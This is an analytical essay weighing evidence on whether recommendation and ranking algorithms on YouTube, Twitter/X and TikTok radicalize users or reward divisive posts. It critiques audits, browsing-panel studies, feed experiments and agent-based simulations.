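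How often people watch problematic videos depends heavily on how they choose among recommendations. Suppose that 2.5 percent of recommended videos come from problematic channels, the highest share Haroon and colleagues found, and that a viewer chooses from eight suggestions at a time. A viewer who picks at random watches a problematic video 2.5 percent of the time, and one who avoids such videos never watches them. A viewer who picks them whenever they appear watches one about 18 percent of the time, because that is how often a set of eight includes at least one. The recommendations are equally likely to be problematic in all three cases. The bot's figure is therefore too high for most people but might be far too low for the few who are looking for this material, so the objection doesn't simply favor the platforms.

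The artificial viewing histories are also a problem, because hardly anyone's first hundred videos are all political, all from one side and all half a minute long. When Ibrahim and colleagues looked at brand-new accounts, 97 percent of YouTube's recommendations were unrelated to news or politics. Real partisans also watch things like football and music, and recommendations based on those videos take up space on their homepages. Later researchers addressed this by giving bots the viewing histories of real people.

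One great strength of sock puppets is that they have no preferences of their own. When a real person watches ten far-right videos in a row, it is very hard to separate the recommender's influence from the person's own choices. When two puppets differ only in the videos researchers fed them, any systematic difference in what YouTube then shows them comes from the system. Researchers can also run 100,000 puppets, and they can test what YouTube recommends after two hours of Andrew Tate videos without exposing a real 16-year-old to them.

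Sock puppets are therefore good evidence on whether the system recommends extreme content, the first claim implied by the word "radicalize". YouTube rarely recommends such content, and does so more often to people whose viewing history already leans that way. Short-video feeds may recommend it much more often, though the tests are small. To learn whether people follow these recommendations, researchers had to record what real users clicked on.

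## The case that users seek out extreme content themselves

Munger and Phillips set out the main rival explanation in *Right-Wing YouTube* (2022). They argue that many people held far-right views, or were open to them, before anyone made videos for them, and that creators began serving this audience once videos became cheap to make. The recommender matches viewers with videos faster, but on this account it mostly meets a demand that already existed.

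### An audience before the videos

One person can make an hour of political talk for YouTube in an hour, without the camera operators, editors, writers and producers that broadcast television needs, and without first working their way up a media company. They don't depend on advertisers either. Fans pay to have their messages read aloud during a livestream, or donate every month through crowdfunding sites such as Patreon, where Jordan Peterson made more than $33,000 a month before he deleted his account. These payments depend more on how devoted an audience is than on how large it is, so a creator with fringe views can make a living from a small following.

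To explain demand, Munger and Phillips point to the loss of manufacturing jobs, social isolation and the decline of local communities, which earlier research had linked to sympathy for the far right. They add that more people now have time to watch or listen, because they are out of work or wear headphones at their desks. Someone who is lonely, angry and free all afternoon may be drawn to a white nationalist's livestream for reasons that have little to do with YouTube's software. Those reasons also make it hard to tell whether watching the livestream changes that person's views.

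Munger and Phillips studied 35 right-wing channels, which they sorted into conservatives, the alt-lite and the alt-right. Viewing of all three groups rose between 2013 and 2016. From the middle of 2017 it fell steeply for the alt-lite and alt-right, even though those creators were uploading more videos, while viewing of conservative channels held steady or grew. YouTube did not begin demoting far-right material until January 2019, so that change can't explain the fall. Munger and Phillips suggest that many viewers had watched the far right only because nothing else on YouTube was closer to their own views, and that they switched to mainstream conservatives once many of those had joined the site. If far-right videos had been steadily converting moderates, the extra uploads should have brought in more viewers.

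The decline is weaker evidence than it looks. Horta Ribeiro, who led the study of commenters who moved to the alt-right, responded to an early version of the paper in *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"* (2019). He pointed out that YouTube had banned three of the five most-viewed alt-right channels in his own data, so the resulting loss of views could be mistaken for falling interest. Munger and Phillips also concede that YouTube might have changed its recommendations before the announced date. By the time they collected the data again in May 2020, people had watched so many of the conservatives' old videos that the earlier trends were hard to see.

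Horta Ribeiro agreed that the idea of an algorithm infecting passive viewers, which the early version called the "Zombie Bite" theory, was too simple. But he doubted that the viewers were already white supremacists who had finally found content to match their views, because the commenters he studied had moved from milder channels to more extreme ones. Existing demand can explain the early commenters, who had few alt-right videos to watch at first. It is a less convincing explanation for the roughly 60,000 accounts that made the move between 2017 and 2018, when such videos were plentiful.

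### Four years of browsing

Unlike view counts, the desktop browsing records that Hosseinmardi and colleagues used show who watched a video and how they got to it. The audience-measurement company Nielsen collected these records from January 2016 to December 2019.

Far-right channels accounted for 0.17 percent of the panel's YouTube watch time in 2016 and 0.30 percent in 2019. The number of people whose political viewing was mainly far-right peaked at the end of 2016 and then fell slightly, and they made up about 0.05 percent of users on average. So a group of roughly constant size watched a good deal more far-right content. A general rise in news viewing, from 8 to 11 percent of watch time, explains only part of this increase. The abstract calls far-right viewers a "small and stable" share of news consumers, which is true of the number of viewers but leaves out the growth in viewing per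 person, which is what we would expect to see if users were becoming more deeply involved.

The researchers also tracked movement between audiences. In an average month, 2 percent of the anti-woke audience moved to the far-right one, compared with 4 percent of the ordinary right-wing audience and 1 percent of the centrist one. Meanwhile, 6 percent of the far-right audience moved to the anti-woke one. A 2 percent chance every month would add up to about one in five over a year, but many of these moves probably don't reflect a change in views. Anyone who watched a minute of political video in a month counted as a member of some audience, so a person who saw one far-right clip in March and nothing else political was in the far-right audience for March.

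To find out whether YouTube caused people to watch far-right videos, Hosseinmardi and colleagues first compared their viewing with what they read elsewhere online. Members of the far-right YouTube audience were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. Members of the anti-woke audience were 2.2 times as likely, even though many anti-woke creators describe themselves as liberal or nonpartisan. When people went straight from a news site to a right-wing or far-right video, about half the time the site was also right-leaning or far-right, such as Fox News, Breitbart or Infowars.

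This match is what one would expect if people bring their politics to YouTube, but it doesn't show which habit came first. Someone who discovered Infowars on YouTube might go on to read its website. The recommender could also be responsible for part of the match. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) points out that many news sites contain Google services, so what people read there may influence what YouTube recommends to them. A Breitbart reader might then watch similar material on YouTube partly because YouTube recommended it based on his reading, though he would still be getting something he had shown an interest in.

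The next test was for drift within a session. If each recommendation moves viewers slightly closer to extreme content, far-right videos should become more common toward the end of a long session. In sessions of at least 20 videos, they were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the beginning. Longer sessions also contained a smaller share of far-right videos than shorter ones. The data include the period when Tufekci and others were making their accusations, since three of the four years came before YouTube's 2019 changes.

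The lack of drift within sessions rules out a rapid slide toward far-right videos over an evening, but not a slow one over months. If a tenth of the videos someone watches in March are far-right, and a fifth of those he watches in April, the far-right share of his viewing has doubled. Yet no session will show any drift if he spreads those videos evenly through every session. A separate analysis suggests that far-right viewing can build on itself. People who watched four or more far-right videos in one session later increased their far-right viewing by about 31 seconds a day more than similar people who had never watched two far-right videos in a row in a session. The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, since a growing interest could produce both the binge and the later increase.

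### Adding up the referral table

The best-known evidence from this panel is a table showing how users reached far-right videos. According to a summary from the lab of Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 36 percent of far-right videos followed another video, while nearly 55 percent of referrals came from outside websites, searches or the YouTube homepage. The lab interprets this as a sign that sources other than the recommender played key roles.

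The difficulty is the homepage, which YouTube's recommender also fills. Here are the figures with the two kinds of recommendation added together, as percentages of each category's views:

| Category | From another video | From the homepage | Both together | From an outside website | From a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far right | 35.80 | 7.85 | 43.65 | 41.29 | 6.36 |
| Anti-woke | 38.62 | 11.98 | 50.60 | 35.51 | 7.46 |
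| Center | 31.96 | 9.36 | 41.32 | 40.17 | 13.76 |
| Left | 40.06 | 10.72 | 50.78 | 33.72 | 10.45 |

Counted this way, pages with recommendations become the largest source of views of far-right content, slightly ahead of outside websites. Outside websites and searches together fall to 47.65 percent of those views. Sources other than the recommender's pages still make up a majority only if channel pages and a few minor sources are included.

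The comparison between categories hardly changes. The share of viewing that came from these pages was about 7 percentage points lower for far-right videos than for left-wing ones, and about 2 points lower than for centrist ones. If YouTube had been pulling people toward the far right in particular, the far-right share should have been higher than the others. Anti-woke videos tied with left-wing videos for the highest share, which is mildly interesting because critics see anti-woke channels as a gateway to the far right.

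The table is evidence that the recommender doesn't favor some kinds of politics over others, but it is much weaker evidence of how much far-right viewing there would be without recommendations. If the recommender delivered half the audience for every kind of politics, the figures in every row would be equal, and it would still be a major reason why people watched the far right.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues say their analysis of pathways places an upper bound on the share of views that the recommender could have caused. This is roughly correct for the final click if the homepage is included, because some people who go from one video to another follow a link in the description or a playlist, and some who click on the homepage choose a new upload from a channel they already subscribe to. The bound does not hold over a longer period. If YouTube recommends a channel to a man in 2016 and he then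 visits the channel's page every day for three years, one view appears in the table under the recommender and about a thousand appear under his own initiative.

Homa Hosseinmardi, the lead researcher, was more cautious than some people who cite her work in an interview for the University of Pennsylvania, *What big data reveals about online extremism* (2021). She said, "I can't claim that there's no fault for any platform," but also argued that platforms reflect larger problems in society.

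### Resentful viewers and the channels they subscribe to

The Nielsen records show what people opened but not what YouTube offered them, so they omit the recommendations people ignored. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) recorded both. Its 1,181 American participants installed a browser extension that logged their browsing and saved a copy of each YouTube video page, including the recommendations on it. The study ran from July to December 2020, and half of the participants took part for at least 133 days. It included extra people who used YouTube heavily or had expressed strong resentment in earlier surveys, and the researchers weighted the results to resemble the adult population.

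They sorted political channels into mainstream media, "alternative" channels (roughly the anti-woke group), and "extremist" channels (roughly the far right). Over the study period, 15.4 percent of participants watched at least one alternative video and 6.1 percent watched at least one extremist video. Extremist videos made up 0.51 percent of all views.

A tiny group did most of this viewing. About seven people, or 0.6 percent of participants, accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist videos, and 1.7 percent accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on alternative ones. Mainstream media views were also concentrated, but much less so, with 3.8 percent of participants accounting for 80 percent of them.

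The researchers had survey answers from 851 of the participants, collected in late 2018, well before the extension recorded anything. The survey included standard scales for hostile sexism, meaning resentment toward women, and for racial resentment. Each scale predicted time spent on alternative and extremist channels when Chen and colleagues tested it alone, but only hostile sexism did when they tested both together. Their model predicts that a typical participant with the lowest possible sexism score would watch 0.4 minutes of videos from alternative channels a week, and one with the highest possible score 383 minutes. Hostile sexism did not predict how much mainstream news people watched, so the scale is not just a measure of interest in politics. Participants' feelings toward Jews did not predict time on alternative or extremist channels, which is surprising given what some of these channels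 say about Jews.

The direction of the sexism result is believable, but its size is very uncertain. The predicted 383 minutes has a range of 76 minutes to 32 hours, which is expected when a few people do most of the watching.

Subscriptions were at least as strong a sign that users sought out this content. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7 percent of extremist views, and people who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 92.9 percent of alternative views. Among people who had watched any extremist video, subscribers averaged 14.6 minutes a week and everyone else about two seconds. The share of visits from outside YouTube differed less, at about half for alternative and extremist videos and 41 percent for ordinary videos. The clearest difference was that 9.3 percent of extremist views came right after a visit to a fringe social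 network such as Gab or 4chan.

The saved pages show that both YouTube's recommendations and users' choices led people to more alternative and extremist videos. On pages with an extremist video, 54.3 percent of the recommendations were for alternative or extremist videos, as were 73.8 percent of the recommendations that people followed. These viewers therefore chose such videos more often than they would have by picking at random from the list. On pages with an alternative video, the difference was small, with such videos making up 50.3 percent of the recommendations shown and 53.7 percent of those followed. People watching mainstream news or nonpolitical videos rarely saw such recommendations and almost never clicked on them.

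### Counting rabbit holes

Most earlier arguments about rabbit holes did not define the term. Chen and colleagues defined it by four conditions and counted how many video visits still qualified as they added each one.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video is from a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
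| The person does not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person does not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Sequences that met all four conditions and ended at an extremist video made up 0.002 percent of visits and involved 1 percent of participants. Chen and colleagues also found no trend toward more alternative or extremist viewing in longer sessions, which matches the results from the Nielsen panel.

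One visit in 10,000 seems negligible, but 3 percent of people in less than half a year does not. Neither column measures whether those people were harmed. The share of visits is tiny partly because people watch so many videos; even mainstream news made up only 3.57 percent of views.

The conditions are also strict. They capture a person's first steps into a new kind of content, but not how far he goes afterward. A man who subscribes to one extremist channel and finds five more through recommendations never meets the fourth condition, although many people would call that a rabbit hole. Neither does anyone who moves from one extremist channel to a nastier one, because both have the same label.

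Even the figure in the first row may be too low. Alternative and extremist channels received 3.47 percent of all views, so 0.17 percent of visits means that people reached only about one in twenty of these videos by following a recommendation. But Chen and colleagues report in the same paper that roughly a third of visits to such videos came directly from another video. Playlists and links in descriptions could account for some of the gap, and the extension may have missed some recommendations. It also saved copies of video pages, so suggestions on the homepage don't seem to be counted. Chen and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds.

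Correcting for these problems would not make 0.01 percent a large number. If YouTube had routinely sent ordinary viewers to white nationalists in late 2020, even an incomplete count would have been much higher.

### Where the demand came from

A subscription shows that a user chose a channel, but not how the user found it, and many people find channels through recommendations. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* points out that the subscriptions in Chen's study show that personal preferences matter, but do not rule out that the algorithm first led users to those channels.

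The same problem affects the measure of attitudes. Chen and colleagues measured resentment in 2018, before the viewing they recorded but after YouTube had been recommending videos for years. They acknowledge that its recommendations may have introduced some participants to this material, and made them more resentful, before the survey. Someone whom recommendations had made resentful in 2016 would enter the study in 2020 as a resentful subscriber who goes straight to his favorite channels. He would look the same in the data as someone who had been resentful all his life and found those channels without recommendations.

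Researchers could separate existing demand from demand created by recommendations if they followed a panel from before people's first exposure. The Nielsen data cover four years and must include some first encounters, but the referral table combines first and later views of far-right videos. Splitting them would be useful, because the case for existing demand would be considerably weaker if first visits came from recommendations much more often than later ones.

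But racism and sexism are much older than YouTube, and if recommendations could easily create a taste for extremist channels, it would be hard to explain why so few of the site's huge audience watched them. More plausibly, recommendations sometimes introduced these channels to people who were already receptive. Both sides could accept this and still disagree about whether those people would have found the channels anyway.

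Munger has since moved away from treating demand as fixed. *The YouTube Apparatus* (Munger, 2024) describes radicalization as the result of fast feedback through views, likes and comments, with audiences and creators "radicalizing each other". In this account, demand is real but partly shaped by what people have already watched.

Sarmad Chandio and Rishab Nithyanand tried to observe this in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, asking how willing they were to support groups that broke the law or used violence for causes they believed in. The polling company YouGov recorded the respondents' YouTube viewing between the two surveys. Of the 158 people who became markedly more extreme, only 52 had watched enough videos to study. The researchers compared these 52 with 286 people whose attitudes stayed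 about the same.

The 52 watched videos with 6.8 percent more angry language and 13 percent more language of grievance. This is consistent with angry videos making people more extreme, but the changes over the year are not. Anger and grievance declined in what this group watched, while anger increased in what the stable group watched. The survey measure is also noisy. Each person answered about two issues, and the researchers kept whichever answer had moved further toward extremism. Random fluctuation alone would then make the average person look more extreme a year later.

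To compare supply with demand, Chandio and Nithyanand tested whether the language in new videos on one day helped predict the language in what people watched several days later, beyond what earlier viewing predicted. They then ran the same test in reverse. For the group that became more extreme, production helped predict viewing on three of six measures, while viewing helped predict production on only one of those three, anger. They conclude that changes in production mostly come before changes in viewing, and that angry content involves a feedback loop.

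The data are too weak to support that conclusion. They ran 24 such tests and reported, for each, the time lag that gave the strongest result, so some of the six significant findings are probably due to chance. The 52 favored mostly news channels, including MSNBC, CNN and Fox News, which seem unlikely to respond within three days to a shift in such viewers' tastes. Russia also invaded Ukraine during the year studied, which would have changed both what news channels produced and what people watched. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't establish causation. Still, following the same people's attitudes and viewing together is the right design for this question, and it could be very informative with several thousand heavy viewers.

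### Phones and short videos

Neither Chen's extension nor Nielsen's panel covered mobile devices, which already accounted for 60 percent of YouTube viewing by January 2018, according to Google data that Munger and Phillips cite. The best browsing evidence therefore leaves out most of the viewing. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results, because people on phones may rely more on the homepage and autoplay, or they may arrive more often through links from friends. YouGov's tracking uses an app as well as a browser extension, so Chandio and Nithyanand may have captured some phone viewing, but they don't report it separately.

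A referral table would be meaningless for short-video feeds, because the previous page is nearly always the previous video, and the recommender selected both. The next video starts by itself, so TikTok users have only what *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) calls "indirect" agency, such as liking or sharing videos to influence the feed. Demand shows up only in how long people stay before they swipe.

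Researchers can't easily see that either. They depend mostly on users who download their own records and donate them, as in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), which drew on 4.2 million TikTok viewings. Each donated history goes back only 180 days and lists a link and start time for every video. It doesn't record how the video reached the user. It also omits viewing time, which the researchers had to infer.

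Even collecting TikTok viewing histories is difficult. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American elections, collected YouTube histories from 1,149 participants but TikTok data from only 466, partly because TikTok can take several days to prepare the files. Only 119 of the TikTok files contained any viewing history. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) surveyed earlier research on TikTok's recommendations and found no work that linked changes in a user over time to what the app had recommended. The evidence that viewers seek out extreme videos comes almost entirely from people at computers, on a site where they could choose what to watch next.

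## The case that ranking does its harm by rewarding divisive posts

Many critics of engagement ranking say that it fills ordinary feeds with hostile political posts, and that politicians, journalists and creators notice what does well and write more of it. This charge would hold even if hardly anyone watched the small set of extreme channels at issue in the dispute about rabbit holes. The psychologist Jay Van Bavel makes a version of this case when he calls social media a "funhouse mirror" of society, in a lecture covered in Lloyd's *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026). He blames the companies only in part: asked in *The Funhouse Mirror* (Sustainable Media Center, 2026) whether platforms give audiences the conflict they crave or manufacture it, he said they do both.

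### Ten tweets from each feed

The best evidence on what ranking adds comes from Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked for each person, and covered the page so they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. This chronological feed keeps the user's choice of whom to follow but removes the ranking.

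Participants then read both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them think better or worse of each side. The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed vary. By a common rule of thumb in psychology, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

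| What participants reported | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger of the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger of the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Reader's own anger, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility toward the other side | +0.24 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
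| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranking clearly favored angry political tweets but only slightly changed how readers felt about their opponents. The last two rows matter most for the argument about demand. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Yet participants barely preferred the tweets it picked, and they liked its political picks less than the political tweets in the chronological feed. So what users say they want can't fully explain why the ranked feed shows so many angry tweets.

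Milli and colleagues also tested the obvious remedy by building each person a new feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about their opponents afterward. Many people who say they are tired of hostility online apparently object mainly to hostility toward their own side. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one worked better, cutting hostility sharply without showing people more tweets from their own side.

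The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more often Democrats (56 percent, against 43 percent in a national survey). A bigger problem is that the ranked feed included tweets from strangers and the chronological feed did not, so some of the extra anger might come from those tweets rather than from sorting the tweets of people the user follows. Twitter did both to increase engagement, so the distinction doesn't excuse the company, but it matters to anyone deciding which of the two to change.

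### Chips, salad and session length

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how even a company that cares only about its users' happiness could fail to show them things they are glad to have seen. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it. The guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. Refilling it would have been right if it had held salad.

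In their model, a user looks at one item after another. Each item is worth *v* to the user for as long as they still want to be there, and costs them *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing. After each item there is a probability *q* that they still want more. There is also a probability *p* that the item hooks them, in which case they go on to the next one without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness". A user who has had enough but keeps getting hooked loses *W* on every further item and gains nothing. On average:

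items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit the user wants, and the second covers the part after that. If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away. Here is an example with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
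| Stays interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

A company that measures session length sees the same rise from five items to nine whether it has made its users much better off or much worse off. If it keeps making the content more moreish, viewing peaks at ten items, where p is 5/6 and the user gets no net benefit. Past that point the user quits, which the company could not have foreseen from its data.

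The model gives good reason to doubt that harm on this scale would take a greedy or malicious company. But it isn't about politics, and the chips could just as well be videos of people restoring old tools. In some versions, moreishness and value rise together, so more engagement is good for the user up to a point. Two findings suggest that angry political posts are chips. The ranked feed kept people on the site longer in Twitter's own experiments, yet participants in the audit liked its political tweets less.

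The model also treats the considered preference as the real one, which is a value judgment. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say, partly because people like to give respectable answers. Someone may tell a researcher that they want less political fighting and still enjoy it when they see it.

### What the 2026 study of X measured

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), measured whether the posts that X promotes express the values its users say they hold. It did not measure anger. When several outlets covered the paper in August 2026, they reported that X's algorithm promotes "ragebait", a word that came from the press. One example is Gault's article for 404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

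Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, the last weeks of a presidential campaign. Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and a language model labeled the values expressed in posts from their feeds. The researchers then looked only at posts from accounts each participant followed and checked which of these X had moved into the "For You" feed. This excluded posts from strangers, which might have distorted the Twitter audit.

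The researchers compared each user's ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts, on a scale where +1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Posts from followed accounts scored +0.30, so people mostly follow accounts that share their values. The values X promoted scored −0.15 overall, with −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, the figures were −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch is consistent only for Democrats.

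Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People's likes and reposts matched their values well, but their replies matched much less well. Democrats' replies went slightly against their values (−0.07), presumably because they were arguing. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of reactions, but under the revised weights that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted for 27 times as much as a predicted like. If all the other reactions were likes, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total score. A Democrat who argues with a post about border security would then get more posts on that subject and argue with those too.

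This is plausible and consistent with how ranking scores are calculated, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had 961 labeled reactions from 149 people. If 6.8 percent were replies, the analysis of what people reply to rests on about 65 replies. Ziv Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test with more data. Epstein also told Gault that he didn't know why the effect was larger for Democrats, and that X might simply have more right-wing content.

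Another explanation doesn't involve anger. X gave the biggest boost to posts expressing rule-following, security and tradition, and demoted posts expressing caring and dependability. People in most countries rank caring and dependability among their most important values. A feed that showed everyone fewer posts about caring would therefore clash with most users' values, even if it weren't tailored to what provokes each of them.

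Stanford HAI's own article about the study, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), makes a stronger claim than the paper. It reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for likes and reposts. The study does establish that engagement is a poor guide to what people say they care about. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers points the same way. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues let users choose values and reordered 188 of their feeds to match. The new order was almost unrelated to Twitter's, scoring 0.06 on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 an unrelated one.

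### From one rewarded post to a different supply

So far we have assumed that ranking chooses from a fixed pool of posts. The more serious charge is that ranking changes the pool. Suppose a member of Congress posts a summary of her water bill and then a jab at the other party, and the jab reaches ten times as many people. She posts more jabs. Her colleagues, who can see her numbers, do the same, and so does her opponent for the seat. After a year or two, even a voter who reads a chronological feed sees more jabs, because the people he follows now write more of them.

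Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, calls ranking a "selection environment". The term is apt because the mix of posts could become more divisive even if no author learned to write more divisively. Authors who attack others would gain followers, while those who write about topics like water bills would get discouraged and post less.

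There is plenty of evidence for the first step, that divisive posts are rewarded. *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of Congress, in which partisan attacks got far more engagement than posts about legislative work. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found a similar pattern on Facebook and Twitter in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*. They warned that their results were correlational and that they couldn't tell how much the algorithms contributed. It may well be that readers reward attacks of their own accord and ranking multiplies the reward.

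Authors seem to repeat what gets rewarded. The psychologist William Brady and his colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users and reported in 2021 that people who got more likes and retweets for expressing outrage expressed more of it later. In their experiments on a mock social network, changing the feedback changed what participants chose to post. Other rewards can also influence posting. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, argue that feedback about whether readers trust a post reduces misinformation.

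In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to give more weight to comments and reshares, with the stated aim of getting friends and family to interact more. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from internal company documents, that European political parties had complained to Facebook that the change pushed them toward attacks. The team running one Polish party's accounts estimated that the change had raised the negative share of the party's posts from 50 to 80 percent. That figure is a rough estimate rather than a count, and it comes from people with a reason to blame Facebook. Still, parties rarely admit to becoming nastier, and Facebook's own researchers took the complaint seriously enough to record it.

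Munger and Phillips pointed out that YouTube creators have another reason to cater to devoted viewers, because many creators rely on donations for their income. But that incentive would exist even without ranking.

The last step, a lasting change in the pool as a whole, is the hardest to demonstrate. Platforms usually change their ranking for everyone within a short time, which leaves no comparison group. Politics also changes over the same period. American politicians, for example, became more hostile to each other after 2016 for many reasons.

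If ranking has changed what people post, experiments on readers would miss most of the effect. For example, suppose 10 percent of posts would be hostile without ranking, and years of ranking have raised this to 20 percent. Researchers who gave half their volunteers a chronological feed, in which 20 percent of posts are hostile, and the other half a ranked feed, in which 25 percent are, would measure an effect of 5 percentage points, though the total effect of ranking is 15. Clementson therefore thinks serious harm is compatible with mixed results from experiments on readers, such as the one in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Milli and colleagues make the same point about their own audit, because the posts in their chronological feed came from authors who had been writing for the algorithm for years, and from accounts that users had often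 discovered through it.

The argument is sound, but someone who believes in producer effects can use it to explain away any experiment that finds little effect on readers. The claim therefore needs a test that it could fail. For example, a platform could change its ranking in one country a year before doing so in a similar one, and researchers could count the hostile posts by politicians in both.

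### Hostility and radicalization

A feed full of angry tweets isn't what most people mean by radicalization. A Democrat who loathes Republican senators may hold the same views on taxes and health care as he did ten years ago, and have no sympathy for anyone who physically attacks them. Political scientists call the gap between warmth toward one's own party and warmth toward the other affective polarization, and it can grow without anyone's opinions becoming more extreme.

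Contempt for the other party overlaps somewhat with radicalization, since the definition that Ribeiro and colleagues started from covers feelings that justify violence, and contempt could be an early stage of that. But the audit found a drop of 0.17 standard deviations in people's opinion of the other side, which is far from support for violence. It measured how people felt just after reading each tweet, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that these changes may not last.

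Critics would do better to present the spread of hostility as a separate harm from radicalization. It is probably much milder for each person than recruitment into the alt-right, but it affects far more people, since almost everyone with an account sees some political posts. The audit is quite good evidence that ranking spreads hostility but almost no evidence that it creates extremists, so calling the harm radicalization makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

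### Would hostility spread without ranking?

Some divisive content would surely exist without ranking, since American talk radio was full of it long before social media. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, went further and argued that the trouble may lie more in social networks themselves than in their algorithms. They simulated a network of 500 users, each played by a language model given the age, income, party and interests of a real respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users read headlines and decided whether to post, repost or follow someone.

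The simulated users sorted themselves by party. Of the links between users who had a party, about 92 percent joined members of the same party. A tenth of the posts got 90 percent of the reposts. More partisan users also had somewhat more followers and reposts, but the correlations were only about 0.1, so partisanship accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in each. In one of the five runs, the correlation with followers was practically zero.

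Larooij and Törnberg's simulation used a simple form of engagement ranking, although they present these problems as arising without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization. Half of each user's timeline consisted of posts from strangers, and the software favored posts that many others had already reposted. The better test is a variant that showed the strangers' posts newest first. In that variant, attention became much more equal, and the most popular user had 56 followers instead of 203. But users still followed their own party, and the link between partisanship and popularity grew stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when popular ones no longer dominate the timeline.

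This is a useful warning to anyone who expects a chronological feed to fix political conversation. But it is weak evidence about hostility, because the simulation measured how partisan the popular users were, not how nasty their posts were, and the two don't always go together. Language models told to play a Republican or a Democrat may also act more like caricatures than real voters do. Larooij and Törnberg call the results a starting point and acknowledge that such simulations are hard to check against real behavior.

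One later simulation did pass a partial check. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes 13,835 simulated users who reacted to real posts from X. When the researchers added verified news to these users' feeds, engagement with news rose, as it had in a comparable study of people. That is some reason to trust simulated users to predict whether people will click on a news story. It is little evidence that they can predict who becomes popular after thousands of rounds of following and reposting, where small errors in each decision could add up.

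Evidence from real networks suggests that readers' own preferences account for part of the reward divisive posts get. PsyPost's *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news* describes a study of news posts from January 2024 on seven platforms, including X, LinkedIn, Gab and Mastodon. On all seven, a user's posts of lower-quality news got more engagement on average than the same user's posts of better news, even where no algorithm ranked the posts. If readers reward low-quality news without any help from ranking, they probably reward hostile news too, though the two aren't the same. The Twitter audit suggests that ranking adds to this, since the people its participants followed were already posting some angry tweets, and the ranked feed was angrier still.

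## What recommendations add to what users would have watched anyway

Suppose a bot copies a man's viewing history, follows YouTube's recommendations from there, and lands on far-right videos one time in five. If the man would have picked far-right videos one time in three without recommendations, the recommender is reducing his intake, and if he would have picked none, it is responsible for all of them. An audit like this can't distinguish between these cases because it can't measure what he would have watched without recommendations.

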